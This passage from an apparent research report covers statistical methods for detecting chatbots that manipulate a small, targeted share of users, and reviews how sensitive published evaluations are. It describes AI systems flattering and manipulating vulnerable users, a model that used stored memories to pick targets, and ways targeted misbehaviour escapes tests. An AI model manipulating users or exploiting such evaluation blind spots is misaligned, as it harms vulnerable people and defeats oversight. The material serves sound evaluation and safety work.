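The tail average is also useful when nobody knows which groups matter. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) explains that the average over the worst 5% equals the highest average in any group that makes up at least 5% of the population. So in the example, no group of five or more users can have an average rate above 8.6%, whatever traits define it.

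One common formula for the tail average takes the mean of all users at or above the 95th percentile, which fails when many users have the same rate. In the example, that percentile is 1% and all 100 users are at or above it, so the formula gives 1.38%, the ordinary mean. The tester has to average exactly the worst five users instead.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, use this formula to compare eleven chat models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. It probably causes little error there, because their risk scores are graded and few are likely to tie. They argue that averages hide large differences in worst-case behaviour. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have nearly the same mean risk (0.46 and 0.45) but tail averages of 3.50 and 3.78. However, these are the only two models that change order when ranked by tail average instead of mean, so the tail average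 adds little to the ranking. It also covers the worst 5% of prompts, not users, so it can't reveal a model that answers the same prompt differently for different people.

The tester has to decide how large the tail should be. Li and colleagues suggest using the size of the smallest group that must be treated well. In data on blood thinner doses, they wanted good predictions for patients of every race aged 50 or over, so they chose a tail of 5%. Alternatively, the tester can set a maximum acceptable rate and report the smallest group size for which the chatbot is sure to meet it. With a limit of 5%, that size is 9.5% of users in the example, and smaller groups may exceed the limit.

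### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

A test only estimates each group's manipulation rate, and the highest estimate tends to be too high by chance. Suppose a tester runs three conversations with each of 30 groups, and the true rate is 10% in all of them. Each group has a 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% probability of at least two manipulative conversations. The probability that this happens in at least one of the 30 groups is 1 − 0.972³⁰, or 57%. The tester could then report a manipulation rate of at least two thirds for the worst group, although the chatbot treats all groups the same.

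The worst group's measured rate in this test averages 53%. With 30 conversations per group, it still averages 22%, more than twice the true rate.

Sorting individual users by their measured rates causes the same error. Suppose a tester has ten conversations with each of 100 users, and a harmless chatbot gets flagged in 1% of conversations with every user. About ten users will have at least one flag, so the five with the highest measured rates will average about 11%. The manipulative chatbot's true tail average is only 8.6%, though it would measure about 15% in the same test.

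If each user has only one conversation, each user's measured flag rate is either 0% or 100%. The average over the worst 5% of users is then the overall flag rate divided by 0.05 (about 20% for the harmless chatbot and 28% for the manipulative one), so it adds no information beyond the mean. Measuring how unevenly a chatbot treats individual users therefore requires repeated conversations with each user or a graded score.

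Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of differences between groups have this upward bias, including the gap between the best and worst group. For the variance between groups, the size of the bias is simple to calculate:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

In the test with three conversations per group, the sampling variance is 0.1 × 0.9/3 = 0.03, so the measured rates have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points even when the true rates are identical. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance from the variance of the measured rates removes the bias.

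The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't solve the problem because each resample adds its own sampling noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both. On a standard data set about people's incomes, the uncorrected measures showed significant differences in how well a model performed for different groups, but the differences were no longer significant after the correction.

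### Correcting the worst group's score

*Shrinkage* moves each group's measured rate towards the overall rate, and moves it further when the group has few conversations. In the beta-binomial model described earlier, the weight on a group's own rate is n/(n + 1/ρ − 1), where n is the group's number of conversations and ρ is the intraclass correlation. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the overall rate is 10%. If two of a group's three conversations are manipulative, the weight is 25% and the group's rate moves from 67% to 24%. With 30 conversations the weight is 77%, so the same measured rate would fall only to 54%.

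*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) tests shrinkage on simulated trials of a drug that doesn't work in one subgroup of patients. For whichever subgroup looked worst, standard 95% intervals contained the true effect only 81% of the time, compared with 91% for one shrinkage method. The method also reduced the average error for that subgroup from 0.29 to 0.11 on the study's scale, but it made the drug look slightly effective in the subgroup where it didn't work. Reporting the overall effect for that subgroup was much worse, because the interval contained the true effect only 15% of the time.

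This drawback of shrinkage matters more when the problem is rare. In the running example with a background rate of 1%, suppose the judge flags two of ten conversations with an affected user. The observed rate of 20% matches the user's true rate, but the beta-binomial model shrinks it to about 8%. A model with two types of user, affected and ordinary, gives the user a 60% chance of being affected and estimates a rate of 12%. A tester who uses shrinkage should therefore report the raw counts too.

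Other methods estimate results for a small group partly from data on similar groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *SureMap* (2024) also uses data from other organisations that have evaluated the same model. These methods are risky if the chatbot targets only people who are, for example, both in debt and bereaved, because data from people with just one of these traits would make the targeted group look safer than it is.

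Fresh data, as in the confirmation stage of a search for an unknown group, can correct the estimate without a statistical model. In new conversations with the worst of the 30 groups, the expected rate is the true 10%, however high the first result was. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how to estimate the effect of the best-looking option in an experiment, finds that using separate data to select the option and estimate its effect brings the bias close to zero. Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each step. The bias is largest when samples are small and the options are nearly equal. When one option is clearly ahead, correcting for the bias can add more error than it removes.

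A tester who wants to report all 30 groups from one data set can use *simultaneous intervals*, which have a 95% chance of all containing the true rates. The simplest version applies the Bonferroni correction for 30 groups. If each group had 30 conversations and a true rate of 10%, at least one group would appear significantly worse than 10% in 21% of tests with ordinary exact intervals. With simultaneous intervals, this would happen in only 1.4% of tests, because a group would need ten manipulative conversations, instead of eight, to appear significantly worse.

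### Forecasting cases that the test did not contain

Even an unbiased tail average describes only the users in the test. A chatbot with millions of users will meet people and requests more extreme than any in a sample of 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how badly a model will behave on them by extrapolating from the most extreme cases in the sample. Their method has four steps:

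1. For each query in the test, estimate p, the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. A tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies −ln p by two thirds. If this pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a p of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

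Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

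Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other harmful replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* instead estimates the probability of any harmful reply. Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the rest, with good results. But each original request had 25 versions, and almost every request had versions in both parts, so the test shows little about new kinds of request.

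Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, note that the forecast assumes that the straight line continues beyond the highest scores in the test and that the test includes the kinds of input that will cause the highest scores in use. For real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

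Targeted manipulation is likely to violate the second assumption. If a chatbot targets one user in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 users has a 90% chance of including no targeted users. A million users would include about 100, but a line fitted only to untargeted users can't show how the chatbot treats targeted ones. For the 2% group in the running example, a sample of 1,000 would include about 20 affected users, but the tester could then measure the problem directly and would hardly need a forecast.

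Checking the first assumption takes a lot of data. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how heavy the tail of a model's toxicity scores was, meaning how slowly extreme scores become rarer. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to the model's input seemed to make the tail much heavier, raising the measure by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores in the tail, yet it passed a standard test of whether the fitted curve matched the data. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 tail scores per condition.

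*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes a more direct forecast. A developer takes conversations with earlier models, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. The developer can then predict the rates of misbehaviour before release and compare them with the rates afterwards. Real conversations may contain cues that no tester would think to put in a persona. But Eshra and colleagues point out that counting cases this way becomes imprecise when they are rare.

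### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A summary can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

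Aggregate evidence had supported the release. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare the results, people seemed to like it. These tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, choices between two replies, and usage patterns.

Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the evaluations it used for release decisions measured it. The company released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

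The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of users sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

OpenAI describes a general change in behaviour and doesn't indicate that the model targeted a small group, so the episode isn't an example of an average diluting harm to a few people. The A/B tests measured approval, which flattery can increase, so a larger test would only have measured that approval more precisely. A tail average of satisfaction could have made things worse by directing attention to the least satisfied users, but the people harmed by flattery may be among the most satisfied. The exploitable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment also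 gave high ratings to the harmful replies.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. For a tester, this means reporting a direct measure of manipulation separately from satisfaction, so that a good score on one can't offset a bad score on the other.

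### What a report has to state

Kaur proposes a 22-entry template for reporting a test that found no harm. Most entries require only information the developer already has. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. None of the documents described how strongly the trials depended on one another.

The table fills in the template entries that matter most here, using an invented clean result. It adds an entry for the judge's errors, which the template lacks, and separates the groups of users because the template uses one form per type of harm.

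| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | One whole conversation |
| Counts per group | 980 conversations with ordinary personas, 100 with emotionally dependent personas |
| Confirmed cases | None in either group, after people read the 11 conversations that the judge flagged |
| Repeats | One conversation with each of 980 ordinary personas, five with each of 20 dependent personas |
| Correlation | 0.2 between conversations with the same dependent persona (assumed) |
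| Judge errors | Sensitivity 90%, false-positive rate 1% |
| Smallest rate with a 95% chance of detection | 0.34% for ordinary personas, 4.6% for dependent personas |
| Claim | Manipulation is unlikely to be more common than this in either group |

For the dependent personas, the smallest detectable rate would be 3.3% if their 100 conversations were independent. With a correlation of 0.2, it rises to 4.6% under the beta-binomial model. Using the effective number of conversations, about 56, as a shortcut would overstate it at 5.8%. The template also requires the tester to set the smallest rate the test must detect before running the test.

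For a clean result, the last entry is usually an upper limit on the rate. Kaur also asks for the procedure's success rates on a positive control and on acceptable models.

A misleading summary of the example would be: "In 1,080 conversations, including 100 with vulnerable users, the chatbot never manipulated anyone."

An adequate summary of the results would be "We confirmed no cases of manipulation in 980 conversations with ordinary personas or in 100 conversations with 20 emotionally dependent personas. Allowing for repeated personas and for cases our judge misses, the 95% upper limits are 0.34% of conversations for ordinary personas and 4.6% for emotionally dependent ones. Smaller groups that we did not test separately could have much higher rates."

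## What published tests could have detected

Several research groups have tested chatbots for manipulation or related harms. None of these tests was designed to find a chatbot that targets 2% of its users, but we can use the formulas from earlier sections to estimate the harm rate each would probably have detected. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below require a 95% chance of producing at least one genuine case. They also assume the best case, in which conversations are independent, the judge misses nothing, and people discard the false flags.

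### SIM-VAIL

The most detailed test involving vulnerable users is SIM-VAIL, which Weilnhammer and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six intents. Depending on the intent, the user wants the chatbot to confirm a harmful belief, approve a risky action, give reassurance that helps them avoid something, become their main emotional support, play down their symptoms or glorify them. In one profile, a depressed user who has been skipping therapy wants to hear that this is wise.

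Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations, or 90 per chatbot. The chatbots were models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each conversation had at most ten exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 to 10 on 13 mental-health scales, including one for overall concerning behaviour.

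Concerning behaviour was most severe with users who had psychosis or mania and least severe with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. It usually increased as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores and Grok 4 the highest, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

The effect of a vulnerability depended strongly on the user's intent. For example, chatbots mostly responded well to users with obsessive-compulsive disorder, but not when those users wanted emotional dependence or help with a risky plan. A tester who gave every such user the same intent, such as seeking reassurance, could have missed the problem. This is why combinations of traits are worth testing, although here the researchers chose the combinations in advance.

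For comparison, the researchers simulated a psychologically healthy adult with the same six intents, in 18 conversations per chatbot. These conversations scored significantly lower. The risk therefore depends on the user's vulnerability, but this doesn't show that chatbots single out vulnerable people. The two kinds of user write different messages, and the researchers attribute the difference in scores to replies that are supportive for most people but can reinforce the symptoms of some.

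Eighteen control conversations are also few for judging a single chatbot. If a chatbot manipulated 20% of its vulnerable users and no healthy ones, we would expect manipulation in 18 of the 90 conversations with vulnerable users and in none of the 18 controls. Even if all the conversations were independent, that difference would be barely significant (p = 0.04).

Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of single exchanges to check the automatic scores. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the automatic scores, while two doctors' ratings of the same exchange had a correlation of 0.41. The automatic judge is therefore about as reliable as another doctor, but the doctors agreed too little for their ratings to be a firm standard. None of the doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. The study's lead author, a psychiatrist, rated one conversation from each combination of profile and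 chatbot and agreed more closely with the automatic scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.73).

### What three runs can establish

Three runs per combination are enough to detect very common behaviour. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 excluded, at least 518 of the 720 conversations (72%) contained a reply that scored 7 or more for concern. If every combination had that rate, all three runs would miss the behaviour only 2% of the time.

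Three runs are too few to detect rarer behaviour reliably. At a harm rate of 20%, three conversations with one profile will include no harmful ones 51% of the time, and three conversations without harm are compatible with any rate up to 63%. The evidence for the interaction between vulnerability and intent comes from pooling the chatbots, which gives 27 conversations for each profile. The study is therefore much more reliable on which users got worse replies on average than on how one chatbot treats one kind of user.

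The number of runs matters most for the best chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only two of its 90 conversations had a reply that scored 7 or more and was followed by another exchange. The true count may be higher, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored the individual replies. In a separate check, the researchers found that models rated their own conversations about 0.9 points less concerning than other judges did.

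None of these rates describes ordinary use. The researchers told the model playing the user to plan messages that fitted the profile and were likely to provoke a failure, and to stop once it had found one. They also gave every profile the same number of conversations. Psychosis and mania account for 40% of the test, but OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of either. Weighting the results could correct the mix of users but not the effect of deliberately provoking the chatbot. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, also warns against reading the results as estimates of how often such interactions occur.

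### Users in a suicidal crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested fewer personas with more repeats. Its six personas range from a teenage girl to an elderly widow, and each appears at two stages, thinking about suicide and planning it. Each persona had ten conversations per stage with each chatbot, so every chatbot had 120 conversations of 20 exchanges each. The study covered four general chatbots, the companion app Replika and three characters on Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented personalities. A judge model marked nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of human contact.

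| Chatbot | At least five harmful marks in a conversation |
|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85.0% to 92.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Detecting differences this large doesn't take many conversations, but the figures for the safest models are uncertain. Although Claude Sonnet 5 received at least one harmful mark in 46.7% of its conversations, a judge that wrongly marked 3% of harmless replies, with independent errors, would mark 46% of harmless 20-reply conversations at least once. Such errors would almost never produce five marks in one conversation, so they can't explain the 10% of conversations that had that many. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but the study doesn't report comparing the judge's labels with human labels, so the judge's error rates are unknown.

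The table below shows the lowest harm rate each test would have found for one chatbot. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.2 between conversations with the same persona.

| Users tested | Personas | Conversations | Lowest rate if independent | Lowest rate if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL, all vulnerable users | 30 | 90 | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| SIM-VAIL, one vulnerability | 6 | 18 | 15% | 19% |
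| SIM-VAIL, one profile | 1 | 3 | 63% | – |
| Crisis study, all users | 6 | 120 | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Crisis study, one persona | 1 | 20 | 14% | – |

If conversations with the same persona are correlated, SIM-VAIL is more sensitive than the crisis study despite having fewer conversations, because it has five times as many personas. Either test could easily have detected a 20% harm rate if the chatbot targeted every simulated user. If it targeted only the 2% of people with a trait unrelated to the tests, SIM-VAIL's 30 personas would have at most a 45% chance of including one of them, and the crisis study's six would have at most an 11% chance.

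Liao and colleagues tested the public versions of the chatbots, while Weilnhammer and colleagues used the developer interface, without the stored memories that a consumer product may have. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore could not have detected a chatbot that uses such memories to pick its targets, as the therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did.

### Benchmarks for general users

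DarkBench (Kran and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test for manipulative design patterns such as flattery and attempts to keep the user talking. If each prompt came from a different random user, about 13 would come from a 2% group, and the benchmark could detect a harm rate of 23% in that group. But the prompts come without user profiles, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* lists DarkBench among the benchmarks that examine only a single reply. DarkBench may therefore never show the chatbot the cue, like the benchmarks that missed the 2% model of Williams and colleagues.

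Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran 48,540 conversations between ten models and simulated teenagers and adults. Each model had 4,854 conversations, spread over 809 measures of good or harmful behaviour, for an average of six per measure. If a model is manipulative in only one kind of situation, those six are the relevant sample. Even if all six users belonged to the affected group, a harm rate of 20% would produce no harmful conversations 26% of the time. The automatic judge also disagreed with the majority of experts in about one in six reviewed cases. That is far too often for its raw scores to reveal a difference of 0.38 percentage points, the overall effect in the running example with a 1% background rate.

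*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the matched tests described earlier. It gives 20 models 806 tasks, such as a medical consultation or a coding problem, and varies the user while keeping the task the same. One version of the user has no persona, as a reference. In five of the six subject areas, all versions of a task begin with the same question and the same saved reply, so the conversations can differ only after that point. The judge checks whether the chatbot met a persona's need only if the user actually expressed it. A test for manipulation should likewise judge how the chatbot responded to the cue only if the simulated user actually expressed the cue.

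PersonaChatBench measures task success and whether the chatbot met the user's needs, so it would not record manipulation that affected neither. A tester could run a manipulation judge on the same conversations, but most of the subject areas use one small set of personas for all their tasks. With six personas, even hundreds of conversations about different tasks would have only an 11% chance of including someone from a group that makes up 2% of users.

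### Experiments with people

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. The study and its data set are called PUPPET. In some of the six conditions, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden goal, either harmful, such as making the user emotionally dependent, or beneficial, such as encouraging independence. The chatbot received some participants' profiles but not others'. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

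About 21 of the participants would belong to a group that makes up 2% of users. That is enough to detect a harm rate of 14%, but only if all six conditions could trigger the behaviour. The condition closest to targeted manipulation combines a harmful goal with a personal profile. If the conditions were equally large, this one had about 173 participants, including three or four from the affected group, which is enough to detect only harm rates above 86%.

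It would also be difficult to detect that the group's beliefs changed more than other people's. Belief changes averaged 3.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 22. With 21 affected people, the test would have 80% power only if their average change were about 14 points larger than everyone else's. With three or four affected people in one condition, the difference would have to be over 30 points. The researchers would also need to know which participants belonged to the group.

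PUPPET is further evidence that signs of manipulation in a conversation are a poor guide to its effect on the user. PUPPET applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion to the conversations. Only one of the resulting scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14).

Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, was about ten times as large, with 10,101 participants in nine experiments. About 200 of them would belong to a 2% group, but a third of the participants read information cards instead of talking to the model, which leaves about 135. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of the remaining conversations and gave it only a hidden goal in the other half. They counted the tactics only in the experiments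 on public policy. If participants were evenly divided, about 1,100 people had a policy conversation in which the model was not explicitly told to manipulate, and about 22 of them would belong to the 2% group.

In these conversations, 8.8% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 30.3% when it had the explicit instruction. This background rate makes it hard to detect manipulation aimed at a few users. Each conversation had at least five replies, so if tactics occurred independently, about 37% of conversations would contain at least one. A test would have 80% power to detect a higher rate among the 22 affected people only if about 66% of their conversations contained a tactic.

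The judge adds further uncertainty. It was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged.

The table summarises the best case for general users, counting one conversation per person or prompt and assuming that 2% of these conversations come from the affected group and show the cue.

| Test | Conversations | Expected from a 2% group | Lowest harm rate found |
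|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench | 660 | 13 | 23% |
| ImpactBench, all measures | 4,854 | 97 | 3.1% |
| ImpactBench, one measure | 6 | 0.1 | none |
| PersonaChatBench, one user per task | 806 | 16 | 19% |
| PUPPET, all conditions | 1,035 | 21 | 14% |
| PUPPET, harmful goal with profile | about 173 | 3 to 4 | 86% |
| Google DeepMind, all conversations | about 6,700 | 135 | 2.2% |
| Google DeepMind, policy without explicit instruction | about 1,100 | 22 | 13% |

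In both experiments, and in the customer-service study by Jiang and colleagues, the researchers gave the chatbot its motive, so the results don't show whether a chatbot has learned to manipulate anyone on its own. King (2026) adds in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's summary of its study, that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

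### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

The doctors who checked SIM-VAIL also rated how realistic the simulated users' messages were. They considered 80% of the exchanges broadly plausible or genuine and 1% clearly artificial. But they saw one exchange at a time, and a set of messages can be unrealistic even if each message is believable. For example, every simulated user might mention a diagnosis in the first message, which real users don't all do.

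Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared whole sets of conversations. They took about 1,000 real conversations from 16 subject areas, including mental health, and had simulated users attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while language models told to play a user wrote between 309 and 2,102. The models also gave more praise, expressed more joy and revealed more about their relationships, past and plans.

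Giving the simulated user a persona that suited the task made the disclosure of personal information less realistic. The gap between simulated and real users rose from 58 to 92 for GPT-5.2, where zero is a perfect match, and two other models showed the same pattern. This is a serious problem for tests of targeted manipulation, which need personas and depend on what the simulated users reveal. Suppose a chatbot manipulates users only when they clearly reveal a vulnerability, and does so in 20% of those conversations. If simulated members of the group always reveal it but real ones do so a quarter of the time, the test will find a harm rate of 20% when the real rate is 5%. The test could also underestimate harm if the chatbot reacts to hesitant or confused messages, which simulated users rarely write.

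UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, was closer to real users on most measures, perhaps partly because some of the real conversations in the comparison came from the same collection as its training data. However, its vocabulary was much less varied than real users', while the other models' was more varied. UserLM also often failed to mention the colleagues and clients whom real job applicants bring up. A simulator can therefore match the average user and still leave out the details that set a small group apart.

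Liu and colleagues expect tests with simulated users to make chatbots look better than they are, because simulated users are easier to please. In DeepMind's study, however, the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, both with and without the explicit instruction. A tester therefore can't correct simulated results by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

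Existing checks on simulated users can miss important faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke simulated users in ten ways, for example by changing their goal or making them accept faulty work. Three published sets of checks each caught only five or six of the ten faults. Their own set caught all ten, partly because it compares each simulated user with the real person it represents, as well as comparing simulated and real users as groups. A test of manipulation would therefore need to check that each persona kept its traits and goal throughout the conversation.

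### Comparing with real conversations

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 real conversations about health. A judge model rated about one in five as high-risk. When the judge was also given what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Part of this increase may have occurred because the judge gives higher risk ratings when it is told the user is vulnerable, as in the study by Kempermann and colleagues, which supplied the judge's scoring instructions.

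The study measured unsafe advice, not manipulation, and people willing to donate their histories are not typical users. But a data set like this would be powerful for finding manipulation. A group making up 2% of users would include about 25 of the 1,252 people in the study. If each had 12 health conversations, roughly the average here, and about 1% of the group's conversations were harmful, the data set would have a 95% chance of containing at least one harmful case. A judge would still have to find that case among thousands of conversations.

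A tester can also use real conversations to check a simulation's assumptions. For example, people could read 200 real conversations with users from a suspected group and count how many times the user reveals the vulnerability. If 50 users do, the share is 25%, give or take about six percentage points. The tester can then instruct 25% of the personas to reveal it, or weight the results to match.

Logs of real conversations can't replace simulated users, however. They don't show how the chatbot would have answered the same person without the vulnerability, and outside testers often can't see them for privacy reasons. They also can't include replies from an unreleased model.

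### Why more simulated runs don't help

Running more simulations reduces only random error. Suppose the harm rate is 20% with a tester's simulated users and 15% with the real people they represent. After 100 conversations, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 28% and includes the real rate. After 10,000, it runs from 19.2% to 20.8% and excludes it, so the larger test makes the tester more confident in a wrong estimate for real people. Adding personas has the same limitation if one model plays them all with the same habits.

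Using several models to play the users can show how much the choice of model affects the results. Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge, and its average score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.0 to 1.9. They point out that this was still below the next-best chatbot's 3.0, but that score came from the original test and might also have changed with GPT-5. Because they replaced the user and the judge together, the result doesn't show which caused the change. Simulators that agree may still share the same faults, such as revealing too much, so only a comparison with people can measure the remaining error.

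### What a simulated failure proves

The usual defence of these tests is that the chatbot's reply is real even though the user is invented, and a person could have sent the same messages. If someone reads the conversation and confirms that the reply is manipulative and the messages are plausible, the test has shown that the chatbot can manipulate a user. This is a good argument, however rare such users are. Simulated failures are also useful for trying out repairs. In SIM-VAIL, replacing one concerning reply with a safer one made the chatbot's next replies less concerning.

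The defence doesn't apply to clean results, because the simulated users may never have shown the cue that the chatbot reacts to. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low scores are encouraging because the simulated users were trying to make it fail, and did make other chatbots fail. But those failures don't show that the same users would expose a chatbot that reacts to a different cue.
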